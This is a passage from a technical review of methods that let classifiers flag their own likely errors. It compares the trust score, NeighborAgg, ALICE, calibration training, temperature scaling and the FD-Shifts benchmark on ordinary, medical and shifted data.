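The original paper's best evidence came from data with few features. Xiong and colleagues retested the score on such data with the same three types of classifier. The table gives the error-detection AUROC on three of their datasets, which are used to recognise printed letters, classify land from satellite measurements, and predict which credit-card customers will default. NeighborAgg is their own method.

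| Classifier and data | Maximum softmax | Temperature scaling | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, letters | 0.853 | 0.847 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Logistic regression, land | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Logistic regression, defaults | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.676 |
| Random forest, letters | 0.939 | 0.946 | 0.910 | 0.965 |
| Random forest, land | 0.903 | 0.893 | 0.885 | 0.912 |
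| Random forest, defaults | 0.689 | 0.687 | 0.597 | 0.693 |
| Neural network, letters | 0.907 | 0.938 | 0.885 | 0.950 |
| Neural network, land | 0.844 | 0.871 | 0.881 | 0.918 |
| Neural network, defaults | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.602 | 0.697 |

The trust score beat the softmax in only three of the nine comparisons, and two of those three used logistic regression. Logistic regression can draw only straight boundaries between classes, so an input's neighbours often provide information that the model doesn't capture. A random forest already follows the local structure of the data, so the neighbours add less.

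On credit-card defaults, the trust score performed worse than the softmax with all three classifiers. Every score did poorly, which suggests that a customer's record leaves doubt about whether they will default. Theorem 4 of the 2018 paper does not cover finding errors of that kind. For the neural network on letters, temperature scaling alone raised the AUROC from 0.907 to 0.938, so leaving it out of the original experiments may have made the trust score look better on datasets with many classes.

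### Medical scans

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores, including dropout, ensembles, ConfidNet and the trust score, on six medical datasets. The datasets ranged from microscope images 28 pixels wide to retinal photographs 512 pixels wide. They kept the classifiers' design and regularisation the same wherever possible, so that differences in results would come from the scores rather than the training.

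None of the scores consistently beat the maximum softmax probability. Ensembles gave more accurate diagnoses but weren't consistently better at ranking them. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other network designs, leaving out the three scores that took the most computation to retrain, and again no score was consistently best across the datasets. ConfidNet had come first in all of Corbière and colleagues' tests, but it had no consistent advantage here.

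The trust score did well on four datasets but clearly worse than the baseline on two, TissueMNIST (kidney cells of eight types) and RSNA Pneumonia (chest X-rays). Bernhardt and colleagues plotted the networks' internal features in two dimensions and saw that the classes were less well separated in these two datasets than in the others. Six datasets can't establish a cause, and reducing many dimensions to two can distort how separated the classes look, but there is good reason to expect the trust score to perform poorly where classes overlap.

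Suppose 80% of the training scans around one group of inputs are healthy, compared with 60% around a second group, and healthy and diseased scans are scattered evenly in both. "Healthy" is then the best answer for every input, and it is right 80% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. A well-estimated probability ranks every input in the first group above every input in the second. The trust score uses only the closest scan of each class, and which of the two is closer is partly luck. For a fifth of the inputs in the first group, the closest scan is diseased, so the score is below 1. Under these assumptions, an input from the first group gets a higher trust score than one from the second only 66% of the time.

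This also qualifies the 2018 finding that the trust score helps weaker classifiers most. The TissueMNIST classifier was right only 66% of the time, which left plenty of errors to find, but low accuracy doesn't help the trust score when the classes are hard to tell apart.

One of the four better results, on PathMNIST, involves distribution shift. The dataset consists of patches from slides of colon tissue, and its training and test images come from different clinical centres, which is the kind of covariate shift a clinic would meet. The trust score still performed well. However, Bernhardt and colleagues treat all six datasets as ordinary data and have no test images from the training centres for comparison, so the effect of the change of centre on any of the scores is unknown.

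### Noise, clothing and other unfamiliar inputs

Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, tested the trust score on inputs that belong to none of the known classes. They gave random noise and pictures from other collections to two networks, one trained on MNIST and the other on CIFAR-10. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a familiar image scores higher than a bad input. The other columns give the share of bad inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

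| Network and bad inputs | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, trust score | Accepted, softmax | Accepted, trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Gaussian noise | 0.241 | 0.822 | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, uniform noise | 0.212 | 0.951 | 100% | 37.6% |
| MNIST, clothing | 0.937 | 0.960 | 23.5% | 21.8% |
| MNIST, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.984 | 0.979 | 8.8% | 12.6% |
| MNIST, misread digits | 0.863 | 0.865 | 35.4% | 39.5% |
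| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 0.961 | 0.984 | 24.6% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | 0.856 | 0.954 | 89.4% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-10, clothing | 0.924 | 0.907 | 46.5% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10, MNIST digits | 0.926 | 0.890 | 47.6% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, misclassified photographs | 0.676 | 0.658 | 78.2% | 82.9% |

The trust score accepted every image of Gaussian noise on the MNIST network because the lowest-scoring 5% of digits scored no higher than the noise. Its AUROC was still 0.82 because most digits did score higher. If all the noise images had about the same score, an AUROC of 0.82 would mean that about 18% of the digits scored below them, and a user could reject the noise only by also rejecting those digits. The softmax did far worse, since its confidence was higher on noise than on most real digits.

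The cause is the weakness already seen in the laboratory example: the ratio doesn't record absolute distance. An input 100 from the predicted class and 101 from the next scores 1.01, like an ambiguous digit at 1.00 and 1.01. To see how high a distant input can score, let a be the distance from the input to the nearest example of the predicted class, and s the distance from that example to the nearest example of any other class. The distance from the input to another class can't be more than a + s, so

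$$\xi \le \frac{a+s}{a} = 1 + \frac{s}{a}$$

When an input is far from all the training data, a is large and the score can't rise much above 1. Such an input is easy to distinguish from familiar inputs that score well above 1, but not from familiar inputs near a class boundary. Familiar inputs that score below 1 look less trustworthy than the distant input.

The softmax discards similar information. Adding the same amount to every raw output leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they don't reflect the overall level of the outputs. Aigrain and Detyniecki found that this level was higher for correctly read digits than for every type of bad input they tried. They trained a small network to score predictions from the raw outputs, and it rejected noise almost perfectly. But its training data included examples of the same types of bad input, an advantage the trust score and the softmax lacked.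 On misread digits, which they made by covering part of the image with a black square, the three scores performed almost equally well.

They also tested images altered to deceive the network. For one method of attack, the trust score raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.90 on the MNIST network and from 0.14 to 0.56 on the CIFAR-10 network. Despite the large improvement, the CIFAR-10 result was still little better than guessing.

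Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) report more favourable results in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*. They fed pictures of clothing to a network trained on MNIST. The network often classified a shirt as an eight with about 99% confidence, but trust scores were significantly lower for clothing than for digits. Inputs that a separate detector marked as outliers had an average trust score of 0.971, against 1.319 for the rest, which is consistent with the bound above. But for the same pair of datasets, Aigrain and Detyniecki found an AUROC of 0.960 for the trust score and 0.937 for the softmax, which suggests that the practical advantage is small.

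### Familiar classes in unfamiliar data

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest test under covariate shift in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, using 59 pairs of training and test data. In some pairs, a network was trained on digits from one collection and tested on digits from another, such as house numbers. Other pairs used corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, office objects photographed in different settings, wildlife pictures, or reviews of different kinds of product.

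They measured error detection with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold. Each cell gives the average F1, first for a standard network, then for a second design.

| Data | Maximum softmax | Trust score | Self-training ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.467, 0.485 | 0.496, 0.484 | 0.881, 0.841 |
| Office objects | 0.281, 0.584 | 0.401, 0.559 | 0.767, 0.790 |
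| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.505, 0.550 | 0.494, 0.568 | 0.872, 0.860 |
| Wildlife | 0.692, 0.741 | 0.717, 0.737 | 0.796, 0.809 |
| Product reviews | 0.420, 0.218 | 0.414, 0.237 | 0.426, 0.440 |

The trust score did better than the softmax in five of the ten comparisons and worse in the other five. The only large gap was for the standard network on office objects, where results varied widely between pairs. F1 depends on the choice of threshold as well as on ranking, so small differences mean little. These results don't suggest that the trust score finds errors better than the softmax on shifted data.

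The self-training ensemble, Chen and colleagues' own method, shares the trust score's basic idea of checking the classifier against a second opinion. It works in rounds:

1. Train several new networks on the original labelled data.
2. Flag each new input on which their majority vote differs from the classifier's answer.
3. Give each flagged input the majority's answer as a provisional label, and retrain the networks with these inputs added at a low weight.
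4. Repeat, so that the networks find more errors.

In the version shown in the table, training also pushes the networks to represent old and new data in similar ways. The trust score checks the classifier only against the old examples, so a shift can cause both to fail, as happened with the laboratory's new instrument. The ensemble can adapt, but it needs a batch of new inputs and a round of training before it can assess any of them, so a clinic couldn't use it on the first scan from a new scanner. On product reviews, the ensemble was barely better than the softmax with the standard network.

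### Scores that keep the absolute distance

A direct remedy for the ratio's blind spot is to measure how far an input is from everything familiar. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, proposed a score called ALICE that does this. When the only question is whether the predicted class is right, it reduces to a product:

$$\text{ALICE} = P(\text{input is familiar}) \times P(\text{predicted class is right} \mid \text{input is familiar})$$

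For the first factor, they fit a bell-shaped distribution to the network's internal features for each class. They measure the input's distance from the centre of each distribution, adjusted for its spread (the Mahalanobis distance), and then find the share of training examples that lie further out. The factor is the largest share across the classes. An input further out than every training example gets 0, so ALICE separates the input at distances 100 and 101 from the one at 1.00 and 1.01. The second factor comes from a simple extra classifier trained on the same features.

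Rajendran and LeVine report that ALICE ranked predictions better than the trust score and the softmax on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its formula treats every prediction on an unfamiliar input as wrong, an assumption they chose because it is cautious. This assumption suits new-class shift, but under covariate shift ALICE would flag many correct predictions for review.

Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2022) tested their own distance-based score, TRUST-LAPSE, on this problem in *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring*. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. Using a random 2% of the training examples gave almost the same results as using all of them, which reduces the computation needed to search for neighbours.

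The researchers trained a network on spoken digits, then tested it on digits from another collection and on words that were not digits. The network handled the new digits well, so a good score should flag only the non-digit words. On this test, TRUST-LAPSE had an AUROC of 0.74 and the softmax score had 0.62. When the researchers instead counted every recording from outside the original collection as one to flag, the softmax score rose to 0.82 and TRUST-LAPSE fell to 0.51. The softmax score depended mostly on where a recording came from, while TRUST-LAPSE depended mostly on what the speaker said.

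In Bhaskhar and colleagues' main tests of unfamiliar inputs, TRUST-LAPSE beat the best of six other methods by 5.9 percentage points of AUROC on speech, 12.4 on brain recordings from other hospitals and 3.9 on photographs. The 2018 trust score was not among the six. TRUST-LAPSE depends on a capable network, and it failed to separate digits from other words when the researchers replaced the network with a weaker one.

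For monitoring, they use a standard statistical test to compare the scores of the latest 25 or 50 inputs with scores from the training data. In over 90% of simulated streams that switched between familiar and unfamiliar data, this method misclassified fewer than 20% of the inputs. It is closer to the monitoring Jiang and colleagues had in mind than anything in their 2018 paper.

### Learning how much to rely on the neighbours

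NeighborAgg, the method in Xiong and colleagues' table, also compares an input with its nearest training examples. It finds several in each class and converts each distance d into a similarity, $e^{-d}$. A small network combines these similarities with the classifier's probabilities, using weights learned from held-out labelled data. Using several neighbours reduces the effect of chance where classes overlap, and using the probabilities helps on data such as the credit-card records, where neighbours alone are unreliable.

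It had the highest AUROC of the four scores in all nine comparisons. On images, it led the trust score only slightly on CIFAR-10 (0.875 against 0.870) and tied with it on MNIST. Part of its advantage must come from the extra labels, which the trust score doesn't use.

Xiong and colleagues tested NeighborAgg only on ordinary data, and its design gives little protection against unfamiliar inputs. Unlike the ratio, the similarity $e^{-d}$ depends on absolute distance. But when an input is far from every class, all the similarities are close to zero, and the output then depends only on the classifier's probabilities. If a digit classifier is 99% sure that an image of a shirt is an eight, the similarities provide no evidence against that prediction.

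### Comparing an image with a more typical version of itself

Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, propose a score with the same name as the 2018 one that doesn't require searching the training data. Their method searches for a small change to the image's pixels that pushes the probability of the network's predicted class towards 1. The altered image serves as a typical example of that class. The score is the cosine similarity between the network's internal features for the original and altered images, so it is high when the image needed little change to become typical.

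Harikumar and Rana argue that this suits high-dimensional data, where they expect training examples to form small, well-separated clusters, and that it is less sensitive to random errors in the network's weights. They criticise the 2018 trust score as more sensitive to such errors but don't test this claim. One risk of their method is that the altered image may not be typical of anything, since Goodfellow and colleagues showed that tiny, meaningless changes can make a network very confident in a wrong answer.

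On CAMELYON-17, a set of breast-cancer slides whose test images come from a hospital absent from the training data, TRUST had an AURC of 0.10, against 0.14 for dropout. Its classifier was slightly less accurate than the dropout one, so the gain must come from better ranking. On CIFAR-10, TRUST had an AURC of 0.011, against 0.024 for dropout, but its classifier was also more accurate. Applying TRUST to a network trained with LogitNorm, a method for limiting overconfidence, lowered AURC from 0.009 to 0.006 without changing accuracy.

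The comparison omits the standard network's plain maximum softmax probability, the baseline that was hard to beat on medical scans. The ImageNet test used 100 classes chosen for their moderate accuracy and included no rival method. Each score also takes up to 10,000 optimisation steps, or several seconds per image on the study's graphics processors, which is too slow for real-time use.

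## 2022 onward: whether calibrating a model helps it find its own errors

None of the scores in Bernhardt and colleagues' medical comparison consistently beat the maximum softmax probability at finding errors. One response is to keep that probability and train the network to be better calibrated. If better calibration also improved the ranking of predictions by confidence, it would help a clinic decide which diagnoses to check. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on unshifted data in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* and found that most popular calibration methods either did nothing for error detection or made it worse.

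### Five ways of training for calibration

Zhu and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each. They compared standard training with five methods that earlier work had found to improve calibration:

- Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion.
- Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the right class from 1 to 0.95 and shares the remainder among the other classes.
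- Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies confidently. At the setting they used, an example whose true class has a probability of 0.9 keeps a thousandth of its usual loss, and one at 0.5 keeps an eighth.
- CS-KD penalises the network for giving different probabilities to images of the same class.
- The L1 penalty discourages large raw outputs.

The methods did improve calibration. On CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer ResNet, mixup cut the ECE from 0.041 to 0.030 and focal loss cut it to 0.016. The table gives the error-detection AUROC on the same dataset.

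| Training | ResNet110 | WideResNet | DenseNet | ConvMixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.920 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.919 | 0.923 | 0.913 |
| L1 penalty | 0.872 | 0.911 | 0.914 | 0.884 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.903 |
| CS-KD | 0.859 | 0.881 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.853 | 0.845 | 0.860 |

Standard training had the highest AUROC for every network. Its lead over focal loss on ResNet110 is much smaller than the variation between runs, so it isn't evidence that standard training is better. The same group repeated the experiment for a longer paper, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and focal loss came out slightly ahead on that network. The drop of 0.089 with label smoothing is far too large to be noise.

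AUROC fell less on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing lowered ResNet110's score from 0.850 to 0.829, and mixup lowered it to 0.840. Zhu and colleagues also report that the methods made error detection worse on ImageNet for networks of 18 and 50 layers.

### Which users would notice

The damage was mostly among the most confident predictions. A confidence threshold that accepts 95% of ResNet110's right answers on CIFAR-10 also accepts 45% of its wrong answers with standard training or label smoothing, and 41% with mixup. Yet AURC, which gives a lot of weight to errors made with high confidence, worsened from 0.010 with standard training to 0.015 with mixup and 0.025 with label smoothing. Accuracy can't explain this, because it was about 94% with all three kinds of training in the 2024 rerun.

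A clinic that refers only the cases where the model is least confident, fewer than one in ten, might therefore see no harm from these methods, but a clinic that accepts only the model's most confident diagnoses would miss more errors.

Better accuracy can also make up for slightly worse ranking. In the rerun, mixup raised ResNet110's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.3% to 75.4%. AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.846, but AURC improved from 0.089 to 0.087 because the network made fewer errors.

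### Why the ranking gets worse

Zhu and colleagues explain the result by looking at how confidence is distributed. The calibration methods reduce overconfidence by lowering confidence on all predictions, including correct ones. With label smoothing, the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped more than with standard training, so no threshold could separate them as accurately.

They add that mixup and label smoothing worsen the ECE computed on right answers alone. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy among right answers is 100% by definition. Their ECE is therefore one minus their average confidence, and it rises whenever that average falls.

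Label smoothing harms ranking by removing the differences in confidence between easy and hard images. Lower confidence would do no harm if the order stayed the same. But label smoothing sets the same target of 0.95 for every training image, however easy. It pulls an unmistakable photograph of a ship, which might otherwise have scored 0.999, down to the scores of doubtful photographs. This would also explain why the damage appears at the top of the ranking.

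The 2024 paper connects this to grouping loss, the spread in the true chances of being right among predictions with the same score. Zhu and colleagues argue that label smoothing reduces the calibration part of the loss but increases the grouping part. Their evidence is the number of test images with a confidence near 0.95. This is only suggestive, because images with the same score have no grouping loss if they are all equally likely to be right. Perez-Lebel and colleagues' method, which compares accuracy between regions of the same bin, would be a better test.

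### Whether calibration requires right and wrong answers to mix

Zhu and colleagues also describe a more basic tension between calibration and error detection. Error detection works best when right and wrong answers have clearly different confidence scores. The best ECE, they write, comes when right and wrong answers are "mixed" so that predictions with confidence c are right and wrong in the ratio c to 1 − c.

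The ratio is correct, but it doesn't require any group to contain both right and wrong answers. Scoring every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0 satisfies it, with an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 1.

The maximum softmax probability can't reach that ideal, because with K classes it is never below 1/K. If it is calibrated, at least 1/K of the predictions must be right even in the lowest-confidence group. This limit is serious with two classes. For a calibrated two-class model that is right 80% of the time, the highest possible AUROC is 0.875, reached when 60% of predictions have a confidence of 1 and the other 40% have a confidence of 0.5.

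With ten classes, calibration barely limits how well a model can detect its own errors. A calibrated network with 94% accuracy, about what ResNet110 has on CIFAR-10, can reach an AUROC above 0.99. Standard training reached 0.908 and label smoothing 0.819, both far below that limit, so the losses come from the particular methods rather than from calibration itself. Zhu and colleagues accept this and say that a suitable method could improve both calibration and error detection.

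### Training methods that improve both

The proposed method combines two existing techniques to find "flat minima". Training adjusts a network's weights until its loss on the training examples is low, and a minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from several points late in training. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) finds, at each step, the small change to the weights that would raise the loss most, then trains the network to do well even after that change.

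They compare the combination with CRL, an earlier method that trains a network to give higher confidence to images it has classified correctly more often during training. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC, then the ECE.

| Network and data | Standard training | CRL | Flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 0.908, 0.041 | 0.929, 0.017 | 0.938, 0.005 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 0.850, 0.157 | 0.863, 0.110 | 0.872, 0.034 |
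| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.932, 0.027 | 0.942, 0.004 | 0.954, 0.004 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.878, 0.072 | 0.888, 0.039 | 0.895, 0.061 |

Both methods improved both measures here, as they did for DenseNet and ConvMixer. CRL is especially informative because it aims only at ranking, yet it also improved calibration. The two don't always improve together, though. Weight averaging alone raised WideResNet's AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 0.892 but slightly worsened its ECE, to 0.076.

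Flat minima help, but the reason is less clear. Zhu and colleagues argue that if a right answer survives small changes to the weights, the network must favour that answer by a wide margin, so right answers should have high confidence. The same reasoning applies to wrong answers, which could be just as stable. But in their experiments the main change was lower confidence in wrong answers. They suggest that networks at flat minima rely less on accidental features that an image shares with the wrong class.

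They also turned to the method because, late in ordinary training, accuracy on test images kept rising while the AUROC fell. Stopping early would preserve the higher AUROC but make the model considerably less accurate. With flat minima, the AUROC kept improving to the end of training. Xie and colleagues later reported a similar pattern for calibration, which was often best early in training.

### Rescaling the scores after training

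The evidence so far concerns changes to training. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated a change to the scores alone. In their simulation, a prediction's true chance of being right is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The overconfident model only rescales the calibrated model's scores, so both have the same measured AUROC of 0.82.

The exact AUROC for this set-up is 5/6, or about 0.83. No score could do better on these inputs, because the calibrated model gives the true chance for each one. So an AUROC well below 1 can reflect unavoidable doubt about the answers rather than a bad score.

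Temperature scaling, by contrast, can reorder predictions when there are three or more classes. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on AUROC twice, first fitting the temperature on held-out images, as an engineer would, and then on the test images. The second fit isn't possible in practice, but it shows how much there was to gain.

| Network and data | No scaling | Fitted on held-out images | Fitted on test images |
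|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 0.908 | 0.892 | 0.909 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.932 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.929 | 0.911 | 0.931 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.876 | 0.878 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.865 | 0.858 | 0.865 |

Ordinary temperature scaling lowered the AUROC every time, and even the temperature fitted on the test images raised it by less than 0.003.

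This seems to contradict Galil and colleagues, who found that temperature scaling improved the AUROC of most of their 523 ImageNet classifiers. They fitted each temperature on 5,000 images and tested it on the other 45,000, so the gains don't come from reusing test data.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether calibration raises or lowers a model's confidence. In Galil and colleagues' study, classifiers with a fitted temperature below 1, which raises confidence, tended to get better at detecting their own errors, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. Zhu and colleagues studied overconfident networks, which normally need a temperature above 1, so the declines they found fit this pattern. The improvements on ImageNet would then come mainly from underconfident classifiers, which Hekler and colleagues found include some recent designs. Differences in the number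 of classes may also matter.

Temperature scaling didn't always improve calibration either. It raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of some of the ImageNet classifiers, because the temperature that maximizes likelihood doesn't always minimize ECE.

### Repairing a bad ranking without retraining

An engineer can tune a confidence score directly for finding errors. Cattelan and Silva (2023) did this for 84 ready-made ImageNet classifiers in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. They tested many scores computed only from the network's raw outputs, and chose any settings by AURC on held-out images. In their version of temperature scaling, for example, they chose the temperature that gave the lowest AURC, regardless of its effect on calibration.

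One of the best methods replaces the softmax altogether. It subtracts the average raw output from each output, divides the results by their overall size, and takes the largest:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max_k (z_k - \bar z)}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average of the raw outputs and p is a number tuned on held-out images. For example, the softmax gives two images with raw outputs of (5, 4, 0) and (1, 0, 0) confidences of 0.73 and 0.58, so the first looks safer. With p = 2, the new score gives 0.53 and 0.82, which reverses the order. Multiplying all the outputs by ten would change the softmax confidences a lot but leave the new scores the same, because they depend on how clearly one class stands out from the others and not on how large the outputs are.

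This method can't work with two classes, such as diseased and healthy scans. Subtracting their average always leaves the two outputs equal and opposite, so every input gets the same score.

On ImageNet, the gains were large for the worst cases. In Galil and colleagues' comparison, EfficientNet-V2-XL was accurate overall but never exceeded 95% accuracy on the images it accepted. After tuning, it could accept 55.3% of images with a 2% error rate. ViT-B/32-SAM, which had looked like the better choice in that comparison, reaches the same error rate on only 36.2% of images.

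Across the 84 classifiers, tuning reduced AURC, adjusted for differences in accuracy, by up to 62% and needed at most one labelled image per class. Once Cattelan and Silva had tuned the scores, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it did at selective prediction. They associate the largest gains with underconfident classifiers, which agrees with the pattern in Galil and colleagues' temperatures.

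These results also qualify Zhu and colleagues' remark that the effect of calibration during training is irreversible. In the classifiers that Cattelan and Silva repaired, the raw outputs still held much of the information needed to find errors, but the softmax had obscured it. Neither study shows whether the same repair would work on the label-smoothed CIFAR networks.

Normalising the outputs seems to be essential. In the 2024 paper by Zhu and colleagues, the largest unnormalised output had an AUROC of 0.777 for ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.849 for the maximum softmax probability. Other scores designed to detect new classes did no better, with 0.768 for the energy score and 0.690 for ODIN.

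Zhu and colleagues offer a convincing reason. The best rule for finding errors rejects inputs for which no class is clearly the most probable. The best rule for finding new classes rejects inputs that are rare among the known classes compared with the unknown ones. A scan halfway between "diseased" and "healthy" may be entirely familiar, so only the first rule would flag it. Perhaps only the second would flag an unusual scan with obvious signs of disease.

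### How much of the shortfall is due to ranking

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, take up the disagreement between Zhu and colleagues and Galil and colleagues. They compare a classifier with an ideal one that gives the same answers but accepts all the right ones before any wrong ones. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, the ideal version has 100% accuracy on accepted cases until it has accepted 80% of all cases. At 90% coverage, its accuracy is 0.8/0.9, or about 89%.

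They call the difference from this ideal the selective classification gap. In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, the gap at 50% coverage is 20 percentage points for Model A and 4 for Model B. Relabelling Model B's scores to calibrate them leaves its gap at 4 points because the same 500 predictions still rank highest.

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources: unavoidable noise in the labels, the limits of the model, bad ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. They measure the ranking part as the average true chance of being right among the best possible selection, minus the same average among the predictions actually selected using the score.

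This part can be large even for a perfectly calibrated score. In the earlier example with scores of 0.90 and 0.85, it is 0.10, because choosing 500 predictions by score leads to about 50 errors that choosing by true chance would avoid.

In their experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. Rabanser includes the same analysis in the thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) and says that temperature scaling can reorder predictions but rarely does. "Rarely" is hard to reconcile with the ImageNet results, where Galil and colleagues saw AUROC change across hundreds of classifiers, or with the losses of up to 0.018 on CIFAR-10.

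Rabanser and Papernot rightly argue that a method has to change the order of the predictions to find errors better. They also conclude that only calibration methods with access to the network's internal features improve that order meaningfully. This is too strong as a general rule, because Cattelan and Silva's repair uses only the raw outputs.

### Whether ECE helps to choose between models

Across Galil and colleagues' 523 classifiers, models with lower ECE tended to be better at finding their own errors, as measured by AUROC, but the rank correlation was moderate (−0.44). An engineer choosing among finished models therefore can't assume that the one with the lowest ECE is also best at finding errors.

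Within families of similar designs, the correlation between expected calibration error (ECE) and ranking ability could be strong in either direction. It was −0.74 across 33 ResNets, so choosing a model with low ECE would usually mean choosing one that ranked its predictions well. Across 28 versions of XCiT, a newer image classifier, it was +0.76, so the best-calibrated versions tended to be the worst at ranking their predictions.

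Training techniques also varied in their effects on ECE and AUROC. Training first on a larger collection of photographs slightly improved ECE but lowered AUROC. Distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another's output probabilities, improved both more than any other training technique Galil and colleagues compared. This often held even when the imitated network was much worse on both measures. They have no explanation for it.

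They argue that the choice of measure should depend on the use. In one of their examples, an investor chooses between two programs that predict share prices. One is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. The other is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. The first program scores better on ECE, AURC and the Brier score, yet an investor who acted only on the second program's predictions at 0.6 would never make a mistake. In the other example, a weather forecaster has to issue a probability every day and can't hold any back, so ranking is of no use and ECE or the Brier score is the better guide.

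## 2022 onward: finding errors when the data have shifted

Galil and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues compared confidence scores mainly on test data that resembled the training data. A clinic with a new scanner also needs to know whether wrong diagnoses still get lower confidence scores than right ones on the new images. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, built the FD-Shifts benchmark to test this for 13 confidence scores. They didn't include the trust score that Jiang et al. proposed in 2018, so the benchmark doesn't show whether it would have helped find errors under shift.

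### Labelling predictions instead of inputs

Jaeger and colleagues argue that checking whether a score separates new inputs from old ones is the wrong test if the aim is to catch a classifier's errors. Much research on unfamiliar data uses this test.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 scans from its old scanner, of which the classifier gets 900 right, and 1,000 from a new one, of which it gets 700 right. A score that perfectly separated old scans from new ones would get full marks on the usual test, but a clinic that used it to reject the new scans would discard 700 correct diagnoses and accept 100 wrong ones. If the score instead perfectly separated correct diagnoses from wrong ones, the clinic could accept all 1,600 correct diagnoses and none of the wrong ones.

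Under covariate shift, whether an input is familiar is also a matter of opinion. If a classifier trained to tell apes from bears sees a kind of ape that was absent from its training data, people can disagree about whether the image is an outlier, but not about whether the classifier called it an ape.

Under new-class shift, the two kinds of label match for the new inputs. They still differ for familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, because a score does better on the usual test when it gives these inputs high confidence. FD-Shifts excludes these errors from its new-class tests, so its AUROC there compares new-class inputs only with familiar inputs that the classifier gets right.

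The benchmark's main measure is AURC, because some methods change the classifier as well as the score. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better error-detection AUROC than the softmax probability averaged over dropout samples, 0.889 against 0.875. But averaging over dropout also raised accuracy, to 75.5% against 73.3%. AURC takes both into account and favoured dropout, 67.0 against 72.7. (FD-Shifts multiplies AURC by 1,000, so 67.0 means an average error rate of 6.7% on accepted predictions.)

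### The shifts and the scores

The benchmark includes three kinds of shift, of which the first two are covariate shifts:

- Corruption shift applies 15 kinds of damage, at five strengths, to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs.
- Sub-class shift keeps the known classes but changes their source or their variants. CAMELYON has tissue slides from a new hospital, iWildCam has animal pictures from cameras in new places, and BREEDS has broad ImageNet categories with unfamiliar subtypes.
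- New-class shift adds images from none of the known classes. Some are similar to the training data, such as animal species withheld from training. Others are very different, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on photographs of objects.

The scores include the maximum softmax probability, the largest raw output, several measures based on dropout, and ConfidNet. DeepGamblers trains the network with an extra output for abstaining and uses that output as its score. Jaeger and colleagues tested most of the scores on convolutional networks and some on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. For the transformer, they added the Mahalanobis distance from the known classes, which ALICE and TRUST-LAPSE also use.

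### No score won everywhere

The table gives AURC for the convolutional networks, first on ordinary test data and then under shift.

| Data and shift | Softmax | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet | DeepGamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new places | 62.3 → 69.5 | 52.6 → 65.9 | 143 → 144 | 101 → 88.8 |
| BREEDS, new subtypes | 8.19 → 175 | 7.79 → 173 | 8.30 → 176 | 11.0 → 185 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 10.1 → 143 | 6.93 → 151 | 5.04 → 132 | 4.08 → 218 |
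| CIFAR-10, damage | 5.62 → 93.0 | 5.23 → 81.4 | 5.32 → 88.8 | 5.39 → 88.8 |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across the whole range of shifts. Their baseline is the better of two scores, the plain softmax and the dropout average. With the baseline defined this way, the conclusion fits the table, with exceptions on single datasets.

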